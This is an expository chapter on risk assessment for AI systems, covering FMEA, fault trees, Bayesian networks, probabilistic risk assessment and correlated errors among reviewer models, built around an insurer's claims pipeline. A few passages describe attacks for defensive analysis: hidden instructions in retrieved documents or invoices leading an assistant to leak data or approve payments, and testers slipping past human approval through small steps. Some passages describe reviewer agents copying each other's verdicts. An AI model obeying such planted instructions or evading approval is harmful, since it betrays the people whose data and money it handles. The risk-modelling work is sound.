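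Other checklists can help a team get started. Reid and colleagues arrange their failure modes by typical multi-agent set-ups so that an organisation can pick the relevant ones. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) offers just three prompts: the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) pairs each failure mode with a signal that would reveal it, which is useful because a team that cannot name a signal has no grounds for a good detection score.

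FMEA can also be applied to the process of making a model. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divides machine-learning development into eleven steps and lists failures and safeguards for each. For example, slow data collection can leave a self-driving vehicle with a model trained on data from the wrong season. In *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues applied the method to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, then added a first step to look for hazards in the whole system. They also wrote new scoring criteria because the traditional ones were ambiguous for machine learning.

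### Whether two teams agree

Some of the best evidence on how well teams agree comes from hospitals. Two teams in the same English health trust separately analysed the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and the teams scored failures so differently that they would have set different priorities.

Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' work with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of a kind the teams had foreseen. The teams had left out missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, which made up seven of the other nine. Staff report only a small share of medication errors, so this is a rough measure of what the teams overlooked. Still, few studies of FMEA compare its predictions with real incidents.

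People agree more when they review an existing analysis using shared definitions. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,000 industrial hazard analyses of cars that deliver unintended drive force. After training on the definitions, two safety engineers reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the entries. An insurer could do the same by defining what a severity of 4 means before anyone scores a row.

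### Language models as drafters

Because an FMEA takes specialists a lot of time, several groups have asked language models to draft one. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tried this on the Radiation Planning Assistant, for which an earlier team had listed 290 failure modes. Four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, suggested 190 more. Experts removed duplicates and irrelevant suggestions and kept 79 that the earlier analyses had not found.

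Most of the faults were minor, and the experts gave them an average risk priority number (RPN) of 36. Three exceeded the study's high-risk threshold of 125, all because nobody was clearly responsible for a check. In the worst, staff skipped a quality check because they thought the software had already done it.

The models were much worse at scoring. Their average RPN for the same 79 failures was 110, partly because the team kept the higher number when it merged duplicates. More importantly, the models ranked the failures differently from the experts, with an agreement of 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

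Newer models had similar trouble with cars. The nine that Wu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5, identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for working out how the hazard would arise in the given situation was only 0.2 out of 1. For the final safety class, the best score was 0.26, averaged so that rare classes counted as much as common ones. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly put 41% of safety-relevant cases in the class with no special safety requirements, up from 15%.

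*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports better results from automotive diagrams, with 92% accuracy in identifying components and signals and 70–90% in scoring. But the models could not reliably propose new ways to detect failures.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had four models write complete HAZOP worksheets for a piping diagram. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. For now, it makes sense to use models to add failures to the list and have people score them.

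### Combined and unforeseen failures

Critics object that FMEA considers one fault at a time. A row can follow a cascade, as the misread 1 shows, but it is usually scored as if every other component works normally. The detection score can hide that assumption. A team might give the misread amount a 6 because the reviewer agent caught 90% of errors in its own test. The map shows that the reviewer never sees the customer's form, so a 10 would be more realistic and would raise the RPN from 168 to 280.

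Analysing every combination is impractical, because thirty failure modes make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A team can instead add rows for things that several components share. With a row for model M, for instance, the team would see that the extraction model and the reviewer can make the same mistake. For other combinations, the team needs a method such as a fault tree, which a later section covers.

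The other common objection is that a team can only list failures it already knows about. The hospital teams' omission of missed doses supports this, as do Microsoft's tests of real agents. After a year of testing, Microsoft added seven categories in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which reports that the tests confirmed some predictions, falsified others and revealed failures nobody had anticipated. Pooling experience helps, and *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a database that combines failure modes from many studies and lets users submit new ones.

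A stronger reply is that the team doesn't always need to know what causes a fault. The row "The extraction model passes on a plausible but wrong amount" covers errors from bad handwriting, a blurred scan and causes that nobody has thought of. An independent check of the amount could catch many of these errors. Teams can produce rows of this kind by using HAZOP's guide words.

This method works less well when no single output looks wrong. Microsoft's testers got past human approval by using a series of small steps, none of which clearly needed review, even though the combined result did. In a worksheet with one row per step, each step would be rated low severity. The insurer could add a row for the total paid to one customer in a month and limit that total in the payment tool.

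## Estimating the probability of a harmful outcome

The scores in an FMEA help a team decide what to fix first, but the insurer can't use them to estimate the number of wrong payments. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a family of methods for making such estimates. The analyst works out which combinations of failures lead to a harm, then calculates the probability of the harm from the probabilities of the separate failures.

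### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the harm, called the top event, and works back through its causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. The analyst splits causes until reaching basic events whose probabilities someone can measure or estimate. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) advises stopping at component failures for which data are obtainable. In the claims pipeline, that means stopping at whole components, because the insurer has an error rate for the extraction model but none for the parts inside it.

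With the results of the component tests, the tree for a wrong payment looks like this:

- Insurer makes a wrong payment (AND)
  - Wrong decision reaches the reviewer agent (OR)
    - Extraction model misreads the claim: 0.02
    - Policy lookup returns the wrong policy: 0.01
    - Assessor agent errs on correct inputs: 0.01
  - Reviewer agent misses the error: 0.10

The chance that all three upstream components work is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9605, so the chance of at least one upstream fault is 1 − 0.9605 = 0.0395. Multiplying by the reviewer's 10% miss rate gives 0.00395, or about 4 wrong payments per 1,000 claims. Adding the three upstream error rates gives 0.04, which is close to 0.0395 only because the faults are rare. For twenty components that each fail 5% of the time, the rates add up to 100%, but the true chance of at least one failure is 64%.

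Both steps assume independence, meaning that a failure in one component makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The assumption matters far more at the AND gate. If the upstream faults fell on the same difficult claims as often as possible, 20 claims in 1,000 would contain a fault, and if they never coincided, 40 would. The range is only a factor of two. But if the reviewer missed every error that reached it, instead of one in ten, wrong payments would rise from 4 to 40 per 1,000. (A later section explains how to correct for causes that components share.)

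### Minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event, but not if any one of them is missing. The tree above has three such sets, each combining one upstream fault with a miss by the reviewer. An analyst can find these sets without knowing any probabilities. A set with only one event deserves immediate attention because that event alone can cause the top event.

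The reviewer in the claims pipeline never sees the customer's form, so it probably can't catch misreadings of it. If it catches none, a misreading is enough to cause a wrong payment, and the analyst should connect misreadings directly to the top of the tree through an OR gate. The chance of a lookup or assessor error is 0.0199, so the estimated chance of a wrong payment becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0199 × 0.10 = 0.022, or about 22 wrong payments per 1,000 claims.

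The correction also changes which improvement is worth paying for.

| Improvement | Wrong payments per 1,000, original tree | Wrong payments per 1,000, corrected tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 22 |
| Halve the reviewer's miss rate | 2 | 21 |
| Halve the extraction model's misreadings | 3 | 12 |

An insurer that relied on the original tree would spend its money on a better reviewer and gain almost nothing.

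### Event trees

An event tree runs forward from a first failure and branches wherever something might stop it. The one below uses invented percentages, starts from the 20 misread claims in every 1,000, and assumes that some errors are caught by chance. The assessor notices 25% of the misreadings because it happens to have asked for a repair invoice. The reviewer stops 20% of the rest because the amount looks odd beside similar past claims. A quarter of overpaid customers report the overpayment.

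| Assessor notices? | Reviewer notices? | Customer reports it? | Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | Corrected before the decision | 5 |
| No | Yes | – | Payment delayed | 3 |
| No | No | Yes | Overpayment recovered | 3 |
| No | No | No | Money lost | 9 |

The probability of the last outcome is 0.02 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.009. Each percentage applies only to the claims that got past the previous branch. If the insurer tested the reviewer on all misread claims, the result would probably be too favourable, because in practice the assessor has already removed the easier ones.

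### The Reactor Safety Study

Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962, on the launch system of the Minuteman missile, according to Rausand (2005). The best-known early application of fault trees and event trees together is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed a team of about 60 people for three years. They had to estimate the risk because no commercial reactor in the United States had yet had a serious release of radioactivity. The team used event trees to identify thousands of possible accident paths and fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system along a path would fail. They estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

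Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in his short history *The Reactor Safety Study* that the study's summary presented the low probabilities with far more assurance than the limited data allowed. An outside review praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the commission told its staff to use such methods with caution. Two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important possible causes of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident.

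The study's figures imply that the chance of a core melt at any US reactor in the four years after publication was at most about 2%. One accident can't disprove that estimate, but the study was more useful for showing where to look for risks than as a forecast.

The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (NASA, 2002) describes an early NASA calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. The result discouraged the agency from making more such calculations, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

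### Bayesian networks

In the fault tree above, any upstream fault leads to a wrong decision, but the assessor agent might notice that a record makes no sense. A Bayesian network can include faults that only sometimes lead to a wrong decision. It is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the chance of each result for every combination of states of its direct causes.

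Here is the table for the assessor's decision, with an extra column for how often each combination occurs.

| Record | Policy | Share of claims | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97.02% | 1% (from the assessor's test) |
| Wrong | Right | 1.98% | 70% (a guess) |
| Right | Wrong | 0.98% | 80% (a guess) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.02% | 90% (a guess) |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 32 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, compared with nearly 40 in the fault tree, which in effect uses 100% for the last three rows. The 70% and 80% figures are guesses, which the insurer could replace with measurements by giving the assessor deliberately flawed records and policies. The failure in the last row is too rare to matter much.

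The shares are valid only if errors in the record and the policy are independent. That is doubtful, because the lookup uses the policy number that the extraction model read. The analyst can account for this by adding an arrow from the record to the policy and a table of how often a wrong record leads to a wrong policy.

A network also lets the analyst revise probabilities when test results arrive. Suppose the supplier updates model M, and the insurer sees a 10% chance that the new version is weak at reading handwriting. A weak version would misread 10% of handwritten forms and a sound one 1%. The insurer tests the model on 20 handwritten forms, and it misreads 2. The chance of exactly that result is 28.5% for a weak version and 1.59% for a sound one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the version is weak is now:

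(0.10 × 0.285) / (0.10 × 0.285 + 0.90 × 0.0159) = 0.67

The expected rate of misreading on handwritten forms rises from 1.9% to 7%, which also raises the estimate for wrong payments. If the model had read all 20 forms correctly, the chance of a weak version would have fallen to 1.6%.

The starting probability matters when the test is this small. A colleague who started with a 1% chance of a weak version would end up at 15% instead of 67%. Because both people would have stated their starting probabilities, they could see why they disagreed, and testing more forms would bring their estimates closer together.

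The tables soon take a lot of work to fill. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 rows, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Few of those rows will have test data, so experts have to estimate most of them. The pipeline's returned claims and decision archive also create loops, which ordinary Bayesian networks can't contain, so the analyst would have to split the network into time steps, with more tables for each.

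### Probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI

The insurer can start from error rates, but nobody has them for most of the harms that a general-purpose model might cause. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a version of PRA for such models that covers harm to society as a whole.

Assessors begin with an aspect-oriented hazard analysis. They go through a long list of the system's aspects under four headings:

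- Capabilities, such as planning
- Domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- Affordances, meaning what the system's surroundings let it do, such as using the internet
- Impact domains, the parts of life where harm could occur

For each aspect, assessors consider what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it could plausibly get while everything else stayed the same. They look for harm from both competence and incompetence. For example, a model might help someone devise an effective new scam, or its flawed understanding of cause and effect might lead to disaster at a power plant. In deeper assessments, they also consider pairs of aspects.

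Next, assessors trace pathways from the system to the harm, and back from the harm to the system. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant can add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant later retrieves it and forwards private data to a stranger. An assessor could also start from the leak and ask what would make it possible. Assessors can use a list of "propagation operators" to consider how harm might grow along the way. For example, a biased diagnostic model may cause many small harms that add up. Other hospitals may adopt similar models with the same bias, and doctors may come to rely on them.

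The assessors then place each scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The six severity bands run from at least one death or $10 million in damage to at least 500 million deaths. A fixed table gives each pair of bands a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, an outcome that kills at least 700 people and has a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 has a risk level of 4. A year of overpayments in the claims pipeline would probably fall below the lowest severity band, so an insurer would need its own bands.

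Wide probability bands reflect what assessors know more accurately than a precise figure that nobody can justify, but the uncertainty multiplies along a pathway. If assessors know the probability of each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, the probability of the whole pathway could be uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

For every pathway, assessors record the steps, the evidence, their assumptions, and how much the estimate would change if a key assumption were wrong. With such a record, anyone who had the dependency map could have challenged the entry "the reviewer catches 90% of misread amounts" and exposed the mistake in the insurer's first fault tree.

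When members of a team disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and then use the highest estimate that still seems justified. The headline result is likewise the highest risk level of any scenario. These rules guard against underestimating a risk, but they make systems harder to compare. A large team will tend to produce a higher maximum than a small one, and ten scenarios at level 6 give the same headline as one. (A separate table does count the scenarios at each level.)

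### Whether assessors would agree

Wisakanto and colleagues report no test of whether different assessors reach the same estimates. They leave studies of consistency to future work and acknowledge that the risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible. Some experts who reviewed drafts of the framework suggested practice exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. When the paper was published, its spreadsheet tool was an alpha version in early user testing.

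Studies of other rating methods have found both high and low agreement between raters. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight people scored threats that a single rater had already scored. Their answers led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI outputs in mental health. Their agreement was 0.16 on the likelihood of harm and 0.19 on its severity, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes cases, because they held different views of good clinical practice.

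The difference may come from what the raters had to judge. Raters in the payments study received a fixed list of threats and answered 21 narrow questions about each, and a formula converted their answers into a band. In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, assessors also invent the scenarios and judge how harm would spread through society, so I expect their agreement to be closer to the mental-health result.

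### Scenarios or networks

The lack of agreed methods has become a practical problem because the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from the makers of the most advanced models but doesn't define it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to identify unresolved questions. It focuses on catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some forms of loss of control. It compares two proposals, and people behind both helped write it.

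In the scenario-based approach, analysts choose a few representative attacks and estimate how often attackers attempt each one, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does. For the claims pipeline, suppose fraudsters hide instructions in 40 invoices a year. The assessor obeys 20% of the time, the reviewer misses half of those cases, and the insurer never recovers 80% of the resulting payments. The expected number of unrecovered payments is 40 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.2 a year, and at $5,000 each the expected loss is $16,000. In practice, analysts replace each number with a range and run the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges to get a spread of possible losses. They can also estimate how much a new AI model adds to the risk by asking experts to use its benchmark scores to re-estimate the numbers for each step.

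In the Bayesian-network approach, analysts model the whole system of attackers, defenders and AI capabilities, and calculate the chance that the risk crosses a threshold. Crossing it might trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

| | Scenario-based estimates | Bayesian networks |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Expected damage from particular attacks | Chance of crossing a risk threshold |
| Most useful for | Finding the step where a safeguard helps most | Deciding when a company or regulator must act |
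| Main weakness | Omits every scenario that nobody chose | Needs many estimates that few data support |

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models, because different decisions call for different ones. If two models disagree about the expected damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, a company can still choose a safeguard.

Most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, and have been criticised for it. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling such links takes much more work as the number of quantities grows, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Many participants doubted that the extra detail was worthwhile when the data are so poor, since it can make a guess look precise.

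### When nobody can list every failure

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) works best when engineers can say in advance how a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers cannot do this for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. Wisakanto and colleagues largely agree, and add that an AI system may itself find new ways to fail. But they argue that decisions have to be made anyway, and that a rough estimate with its reasoning written down is better than an unexamined hunch.

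A risk estimate that leaves out some failures can support some decisions but not others. It is a lower bound on the total risk if the estimates for the listed failures are sound. If those failures alone carry more risk than a company will accept, the company has enough reason to stop, because any others can only add to the total. If they carry less, the company still doesn't know whether the system is safe enough. A partial list can also help it choose between safeguards, as long as the missing failures wouldn't change how the safeguards rank.

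For frequent and fairly minor harms, an organisation can measure how much its list of causes leaves out. Suppose the insurer checks 5,000 claims by hand and finds 200 wrong payments, or 40 per 1,000. The corrected fault tree predicted 22 per 1,000. Either the components fail more often in service than in tests, or the tree lacks some causes, such as the policy renewed in June. The insurer can examine the 200 payments to find out which.

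Researchers cannot check the estimated probability of a catastrophe against past cases if it has never happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the risk model instead. For example, researchers can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers in a controlled trial and compare the result with the estimate for that step. They also recommend tracking the assumptions behind each estimate and revising it when an assumption fails or a much more capable AI model appears, instead of waiting for a scheduled review.

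## Failures that share a cause

The insurer's first fault tree included one reviewer agent that misses 10% of the errors that reach it, and predicted 4 wrong payments per 1,000 claims. Suppose the insurer adds a second reviewer with the same miss rate and pays a claim only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and wrong payments fall to 0.4 per 1,000. But two reviewers that share a base model, a prompt or a data source will often miss the same errors, so the second prevents far fewer wrong payments than this calculation predicts.

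### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers had the same problem with backup pumps and valves. In 1975 Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component in the group at once, and the rest affect that component alone. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

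If each of two reviewers misses an error with probability *q*, the chance that both miss it is about:

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The first term covers the shared misses, and the second covers separate misses that coincide by chance. With *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the result is 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525. About 39.5 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims reach the reviewers, so the insurer makes about 2 wrong payments.

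| β | Both reviewers miss the error | Wrong payments per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 3.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 10% | 4.0 |

Adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps, because the first term does not change. At β = 0.5, a third reviewer would lower wrong payments only from 2.07 to 1.98 per 1,000.

β is hard to estimate. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites hardware data with values between 0.07 and 0.4, and doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Suppose the insurer rewrites the review prompt and halves each reviewer's miss rate to 5%, but removes only misses that the reviewers didn't share. β rises from 0.5 to 1, and both reviewers still miss the same 5% of errors, so together they catch almost no more than before.

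Components can also fail together without sharing a faulty part, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood describes models of this by Hughes, for hardware, and by Eckhardt and Lee, for separately written programs. Suppose a fifth of errors are hard to catch, and two reviewers each miss 40% of those and 2.5% of the rest. Each reviewer's average miss rate is still 10%, but both miss 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 3.25% of errors, the same as with a β of about 0.27.

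The insurer can also do better than it would with independent reviewers. If each reviewer finds a different fifth of the errors hard, with no overlap, only about 0.4% of errors get past both. Littlewood shows that this is possible in theory if designers deliberately make components different, but it is difficult to find two reviewers with different weaknesses.

### What the components share

Before estimating β, an analyst has to know which components could fail together. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, looks for groups of components that are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For the claims pipeline, the analyst can mark anything that appears more than once in the "relies on" and "receives" columns of the dependency map.

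| Shared item | Components that depend on it | What could go wrong | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | Extraction model; both reviewers | All misread the same handwriting, even if the reviewers see the form | A reviewer on another model |
| Extracted record | Assessor agent; both reviewers | All accept the same wrong amount | Sending the original form to a reviewer |
| Review prompt | Both reviewers | Neither checks the date of the accident | Separately written instructions |
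| Decision archive | Assessor agent; both reviewers | All treat a bad precedent as normal | A reviewer that cannot see the archive |

The second row is the most urgent. Neither reviewer sees the customer's form, so both miss the misread amounts, no matter how different their models are. The corrected fault tree predicted 22 wrong payments per 1,000. Adding a second reviewer would reduce that to 21 if β is 0.5 for the remaining errors, and to 20 if the reviewers miss those errors independently.

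The analyst also needs to ask what each supplier depends on. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and X at the same time. A change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection software loads. The file then exceeded the software's limit, and the software failed. Traffic was largely back to normal after about three hours. Until then, many customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had also failed. A company whose staff planned to use Claude whenever ChatGPT was down would have lost both, although the two models come from different makers.

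If the insurer ran open models on its own machines, it would no longer depend on such suppliers, but its models could still fail from shared causes. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined failures that users reported with DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. The symptoms varied, but faults in infrastructure and configuration were the main causes for all three.

### How often models make the same mistake

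*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurements, which cover more than 350 models. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

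The 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, whereas β depends on how many such questions there are, so the 60% can't be used as β. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and only one question is missed by both. If they chose the same wrong answer to it, their agreement is 100%, although nine of each model's ten errors were not shared. For two reviewers that can only approve or reject, agreement by this measure would always be 100%, because there is only one way to miss an error.

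The 60% figure matters more when a second model rereads the amount on a form and a person settles any mismatch. Two different misreadings would create a mismatch for the person to check, but two identical ones would go through.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a partial exception in generated code, where the stronger models failed in more distinct ways than the weaker ones. Whether stronger models share more errors may depend on the task, so the insurer would do better to test its own reviewers on its own claims.

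Such a test is fairly simple. The insurer gives both reviewers 500 decisions that it knows to be wrong and counts how many both approve. If each approves 50 and they have 25 in common, the joint miss rate is 5% and β is about 0.47. Researchers usually report the correlation between errors, ρ, instead of β. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that converts it into a joint miss rate. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *q*, it is:

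*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test for shared errors that organisations can use without knowing the right answers. They give two models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. When the models answered in text, the test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes.

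### Panels that are smaller than they look

Correlated errors matter even more when an organisation relies on a panel of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that would be worth as much:

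9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

By the same formula, a panel of judges with that correlation could not be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes, however many judges it had. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same quality.

Some of those sentences were ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct, so part of the 9% may reflect reasonable disagreement. But the result was similar on a task of choosing the better of two answers, where the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes.

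A model monoculture is a set of components built on the same base model, training data or prompt. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents with the same base model forecast about as well as 1.4 independent ones would. Their market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report calls this kind of failure monoculture collapse.

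Some measurements exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction, so even independent experts would have correlated errors by this measure.

Checking models in pairs can also understate the risk to a large panel. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pair predicted 2.3%. (Chen calls this all-wrong rate β, but it is not the beta factor.) No vote could have given the right answer to those 17 problems, because no model had it. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared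 error, but the gap is a reason to test the whole panel instead of combining results for pairs.

### Agents that talk each other into agreement

Reviewers with different models can still lose their independence if they see each other's verdicts. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors when it checks properly, but the second follows the first one's approval half the time without checking. Both then approve a wrong decision with probability 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%, slightly worse than with a β of 0.5.

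Reid and colleagues (2025) call this conformity bias. It produces a false consensus, in which several approvals rest on one judgment. Strictly speaking, it is a cascade, because one reviewer's error causes the other's. It can affect agents from different makers, as in the AI Village, and it needs a different remedy from a shared model. The insurer can hide each verdict until both reviewers have finished, which costs almost nothing.

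But discussion can also make agents more accurate. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected one strong agent and six weak ones in various patterns. In a first trial, exchanging answers raised the agents' average accuracy in every pattern, on both mathematics and safety questions.

They then let each agent state its confidence and adopt the answer of any neighbour that was more confident. On the safety questions, accuracy rose from 21% to 43% in a star with the strong agent at the hub, but fell from 17% to 4% in a star with a weak agent there. The weak agents' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. There were only ten questions, so the exact percentages mean little. (A later section covers experiments that give one error to every agent at once.)

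### Fault-tolerant voting

Computer scientists call it a Byzantine fault when a machine sends false or contradictory messages. In the classical result, a group of machines can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of them are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two. This limit applies whatever the cause of the faults, but a shared cause can make too many machines fail at once. If seven agents share a model that misreads handwritten 1s, all seven can make the same mistake and vote unanimously for the wrong digit.

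Zheng and colleagues report that their agents often did better than the classical limit, with six of the seven agents faulty. Their best method trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right, then gave more weight to the answers the classifier rated more likely to be right. With this method, the group's final answer was correct on all ten questions in each task.

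This is a much easier problem than the classical one. The "faulty" agents in the first trial were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini, and they often answered the mathematics questions correctly. The researchers had also picked questions that the strong model tended to get right, so one good agent was always present and the method only had to find it. When the agents' own stated confidence replaced the classifier, the group answered 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions correctly but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

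A more practical test had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals from images of web pages. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, kept each statement that a majority of the models reported. For chemicals with several statements, the results were:

| System | Failures |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 70 runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 runs |
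| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 runs |
| Majority vote of all three | 1 of 70 runs |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, so it protected well against choosing the wrong model. It did not clearly beat the best model alone, and neither did Kohli's panels. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. An organisation has to test the models to learn which is best, but it may not need the vote afterwards.

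The one failed vote happened because Gemini's service was unavailable. The system could normally tolerate one error, but with only two models left, both had to report a statement for the system to keep it, and one left a statement out. The insurer should decide in advance what happens when a reviewer is unavailable, and holding the claim is safer than letting the other reviewer decide alone.

Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the voting software itself failed. At a failure rate of 5%, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model. Adding more agents wouldn't fix this, because every answer passes through the same voting step.

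### What diversification costs

Adding a reviewer from another maker to a monoculture often helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the closest pair, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60.

Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference in correlation among 15 open models when they used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

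This follows from the formula above. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.36, jointly miss 4.2%. At a correlation of 0.26, they jointly miss 3.3%. But if the only available reviewer from another maker misses 20%, the joint rate is 5.1%, and the insurer would have been better off with the similar reviewer. Individual pairs in the study varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%, so it is worth testing several pairs and choosing the one with the fewest joint misses.

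Choosing models by how differently they behave, rather than by maker, helps modestly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), doing so removed about one wrong answer in ten under majority voting. Changing only the prompt is easier but probably helps less. In the study of generated code, programs written with different prompts failed on much the same inputs, while the choice of model made a large difference.

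A second supplier also adds another contract and another set of updates to test. Any second reviewer, whether or not it resembles the first, will also stop some good claims. If each reviewer wrongly stops 3% of the roughly 960 correct decisions in every 1,000 claims, one reviewer stops 29 and two independent ones stop 57. The insurer's staff would check 28 more good claims to prevent, at best, between 3 and 4 wrong payments.

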